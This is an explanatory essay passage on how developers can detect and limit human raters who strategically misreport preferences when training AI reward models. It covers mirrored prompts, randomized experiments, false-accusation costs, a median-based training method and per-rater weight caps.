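Her influence may also be hard to measure. On the 70–30 question, one rater in 40 who always chooses B lowers the frequency of answer A from about 84% to 82%. To detect a difference that small, the developer would need to sample two to three thousand answers from each version of the model. Two training runs on identical data can also differ by as much. Liu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to judge a rater by the finished model, because developers pool her ratings with other people's and often with AI-generated data.

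Retraining only the reward model takes less compute and avoids some of this noise. It is most useful for deciding which ratings to check. If removing one person changes the scores on abortion or vaccines far more than removing anyone else does, her ratings on that topic are worth having someone else review, whatever her reasons for giving them.

### Contested and neutral topics

A developer can compare how often a rater agrees with colleagues on neutral topics, such as recipes or spreadsheets, and on contested ones. A strategic rater has no reason to lie about neutral topics, so her agreement would fall mainly on contested ones, while a careless rater's would be low on both. Honest raters also disagree more about politics, so the useful figure is how much further her agreement drops than other raters' does.

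Mirrored prompts make the comparison clearer. Suppose a rater sees 40 questions about building a wind farm and 40 about building a gas plant. Each question comes with two answers, one balanced and one that recommends building.

| Rater | Chooses the recommendation for wind | Chooses the recommendation for gas |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks clear advice helps users | 30 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Favours wind power | 36 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

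The first rater has a view about what makes an answer helpful, and it would be a mistake to penalize her for it. The second judges answers by which side they take. She may sincerely believe that wind farms are a good idea and gas plants a bad one, and therefore that only one of the recommendations is good advice. The comparison can distinguish a view about style from a view about energy, but it can't show whether the view about energy is sincere or strategic.

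### Telling raters what their answers are for

A randomised experiment comes closest to isolating strategic misreporting, because it changes a rater's reason to lie. For example, a developer could randomly split 400 raters into two equal groups and ask each rater to choose once between a balanced answer about a wind farm and one that recommends building it. The developer would tell one group that their choices will train a model and the other that their choices will be discarded. Because the split is random, the two groups' honest opinions should be about the same.

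Suppose 55% of the group whose answers don't count choose the recommendation, against 70% of the group whose answers do. The standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{200} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{200}} \approx 0.048$$

or 4.8 percentage points. The observed difference of 15 points is about three times that, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 6 to 24 points. If the announcement had no effect, a gap this large would turn up about once in 500 experiments.

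The developer could then be confident that the announcement changed people's answers, but not that they had lied. Raters who expect their answers to count may read more carefully, follow the guidelines more closely, or want to look good to whoever reads the answers. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants learned that a researcher would review how they used an AI system's advice. The review didn't affect their pay, but when the advice differed from their first answer, they followed it about 72% of the time, compared with 79% in the other group, and did worse at the task as a result.

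To rule out this kind of effect, the developer should tell both groups that somebody will review their work. It should also ask raters about wind power some weeks earlier, in a seemingly unrelated survey. Strategic raters should move towards their own side once their answers count, so supporters and opponents should move apart. Greater care or a wish to please would more naturally move both in the same direction. In the table, three-quarters of each group support wind power, and both patterns produce the same overall result of 55% against 70%.

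| | Answers discarded | Answers train a model, if raters are strategic | Answers train a model, if everyone shifts alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of wind power | 60% | 85% | 75% |
| Opponents of wind power | 40% | 25% | 55% |
| Everyone | 55% | 70% | 70% |

In the strategic case, supporters move up by 25 points and opponents move down by 15. The 40-point gap between those shifts is nearly four standard errors, so even this modest experiment could detect it. If the two groups were the same size and equally strategic, their shifts might cancel out in the total, and a developer that looked only at the total would conclude that nothing had happened.

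The experiment can show that misreporting is common, but it can't identify who misreports, since each rater hears only one version. It is also bad at detecting rare misreporting. If one rater in 40 always chose the less popular answer on a 70–30 question when it counted, the total would shift by less than 2 points, and the developer would need about 5,600 raters in each group to detect it. Finding no difference is therefore good evidence against widespread strategic misreporting, but almost no evidence about whether a lone specialist is doing it.

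Raters also have to believe what the developer tells them. If they suspect that their "discarded" answers will train a model anyway, strategic raters in both groups will lie, and the difference between the groups will shrink. If the developer breaks its promise to discard the answers, raters will have less reason to believe it in the next experiment.

### What a false accusation costs

Misreporters are probably rare, so even an accurate check will mostly flag honest people. Suppose 10 raters in 1,000 are strategic, and a check catches 8 of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. The check would flag about 58 people, about 50 of them honest.

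If the developer deletes the ratings of everyone it flags, the harm depends on which honest raters were flagged. A check that looks for unusual answers will tend to flag people with unusual opinions. On the 70–30 question, deleting half of the minority's ratings leaves a split of 82 to 18 and widens the best-fitting reward gap from 0.85 to 1.54. One strategic rater in a pool of 40 narrows the gap only to 0.77, so the filter would change the gap more than eight times as much as the strategic rater would.

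Ghafouri and colleagues found something similar in real ratings, though they were studying unsettled opinions, not strategy. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They split the raters into a more consistent and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and labeled it harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Removing the less consistent raters reportedly changed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. An appendix lists 17 prompts that changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 that changed when only the less consistent half did. The 18.6% doesn't obviously follow from those counts, so it is best treated as rough.

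Consistent raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm, so removing the others reduced noise but also removed the more permissive side of a disagreement. The direction of the shift in scores matters more than its exact size, because a model trained on the remaining ratings would probably refuse more requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

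Low consistency on their measure can also have an innocent explanation. For each theme, such as privacy, they compared the spread of a rater's scores with the spread in random sets of her scores. They did not ask her the same question twice. A rater who gives some privacy prompts a 10 and others a 90, because she thinks only some of the requests are harmless, looks inconsistent even if she would give the same scores again tomorrow.

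But people also contradict themselves without any plan. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, one rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". In PluriHarms, another person gave 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, about 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. They attribute this inconsistency mostly to people forming judgements on the spot, based on whichever words catch their attention. A developer looking for selective lies about dangerous topics could easily mistake it for manipulation. Screening people in advance wouldn't help much, because age, politics, education and personality hardly predicted who was inconsistent.

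When a check flags someone's ratings, the developer should therefore first have other people rate the same pairs, or ask the rater to explain their choices. Losing an honest minority's views would be worse than the extra work, and neither step requires the developer to decide that somebody lied.

### Training on a cautious median

A developer can also train in a way that gives raters little to gain by lying, without identifying the liars. Kleine Buening and colleagues designed a four-step method for this called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is here the set of weights on features such as detail and warmth that makes a rater's recorded choices most probable.

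1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from her own choices.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set containing all the weights that her choices don't rule out. More ratings make the set smaller.
3. Pick one possibility from each rater's set and take the median for every feature separately. Repeat this for all combinations, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each candidate model by the possible median that makes it look worst, and choose the model whose worst score is highest.

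The median provides most of the protection against lying. Suppose there are three raters and enough data to shrink the confidence sets to single points. As before, the model can give answer *a*, with detail and warmth features of (1/2, 1/2), or answer *b*, with (3/4, 0).

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | 1 | 0 (falsely reports −1) |
| Second rater | 0 | 1 |
| Third rater | 0.4 | 0.5 |
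| Sum, if all are honest | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Sum, after the lie | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Median, honest or not | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the developer adds up the weights, *a* wins by 1.45 to 1.05 when everyone is honest, but *b* wins by 1.05 to 0.95 when the first rater lies. *a* wins either way under the median. The first rater's lie doesn't change the median because her weight for warmth was already the lowest.

The guarantee can fail when the model can't adjust each feature separately. Suppose the second rater's weights are (−0.2, −0.5) and the third's are (−0.2, 0.6). If all the raters report honestly, the medians are −0.2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and *a* wins by −0.10 to −0.15. If the first rater again claims to dislike warmth, the median for warmth falls to −0.5 and *b* wins. She doesn't care about warmth, but the lie gets her more detail because the only answer with more detail is also the colder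 one. If the model could change warmth and leave detail alone, she would gain nothing by lying. Features of real answers are often linked this way. For instance, a longer answer usually contains more detail and takes more time to read.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove limits on what a rater can gain by lying and on how far the chosen model can fall short of the best one. Let $d$ be the number of features, $k$ the number of raters and $n$ the number of ratings from each. Leaving out logarithms, constants and a factor for how well each rater's pairs cover the features, the limits are

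$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{loss} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

More ratings per person reduce the gain from lying, because they reduce the estimation errors that a lie can exploit. The loss has two parts. One comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks with more raters. The other comes from estimating everyone's weights, and it grows with the number of raters unless each of them also rates far more pairs.

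The table sets the unknown constants to 1 and assumes the largest possible loss is 1, so a limit above 1 guarantees nothing. Each rater supplies 5,800 ratings, about ten weeks' work at the rate assumed earlier.

| Features and raters | Gain from lying | Loss from the median | Loss from estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 features, 40 raters | 0.04 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 features, 1,000 raters | 0.04 | 0.1 | 42 |
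| 1,000 features, 40 raters | 0.42 | 5 | 17 |

With 1,000 features and 40 raters, the upper bound on the loss from using the median is five times the largest possible loss. A developer would need 100,000 raters to reduce that bound to 0.1. To reduce the gain from lying to 0.1, it would also need 100,000 ratings from each rater, which would take each one more than three years. Even then, the upper bound on the loss from estimation would be very large.

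These are upper limits, so the method may do much better in practice than they guarantee. Some of the need for data is also unavoidable. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that in the worst case every training method in their setting loses on the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$. But the guarantee seems to suit problems with a handful of well-chosen features and people who each answer thousands of questions. Large language models are far from this case because their reward models may use thousands of features.

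The coverage factor adds another requirement for limiting lying, which is that the pairs cover every model that training might produce, since a false report could push the result towards any of them. If none of a rater's pairs differ in warmth, for example, the developer can't tell from her choices what she thinks of warmth, and her confidence set stays wide in that direction. She can't cause this herself, because the developer assigns the pairs.

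More raters bring the median close to the average only if opinions are fairly evenly spread. If 24 of 40 raters give warmth a weight of 0.1 and the other 16 give it −0.9, the median is 0.1 and the average is −0.3, and both would be the same with 4,000 raters in the same proportions. The method would make the model warmer, although the raters who dislike warmth care nine times as much.

### Capping each person's weight

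A much simpler protection is to cap each rater's share of the ratings on a topic, which doesn't require estimating anybody's preferences. Suppose one rater supplied 1,000 of the 10,000 ratings on energy policy and always chose B. Counting each of her ratings as 0.23 of a rating cuts her share from 10% to 2.5%. The reward gap on the 70–30 question then rises from 0.53 to 0.77, close to the 0.85 that honest ratings would produce.

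The cap doesn't remove her reason to lie, since choosing B every time still gives her the most influence. It also makes worse use of ratings from an honest person who works quickly. On a topic with only four qualified raters, no cap can bring everyone's share below 25%, so the developer has to find more raters or rely less on their ratings. Someone with several accounts can get around both a cap and the median, which counts each account as a separate person.

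A developer that estimates raters' weights separately can cap their strength too, by scaling each rater's reported weights to the same overall size. This stops the lone liar from ruining the result for everyone, because her 39 colleagues then outweigh her 39 to one. But the developer no longer learns who cares most.

Scaling doesn't stop smaller lies. In the original example, it changes the first rater's false report of (1, −1) to about (0.71, −0.71). *b* still wins, by 0.53 to 0.50, when that report is added to the second rater's (0, 1). Under the median, the first rater could not have gained by lying if the model could adjust detail and warmth separately. A cap gives no such guarantee, but it works with 40 raters and any number of features. A developer can apply the simplest form of the cap to ordinary pooled training if it knows which account gave each rating.
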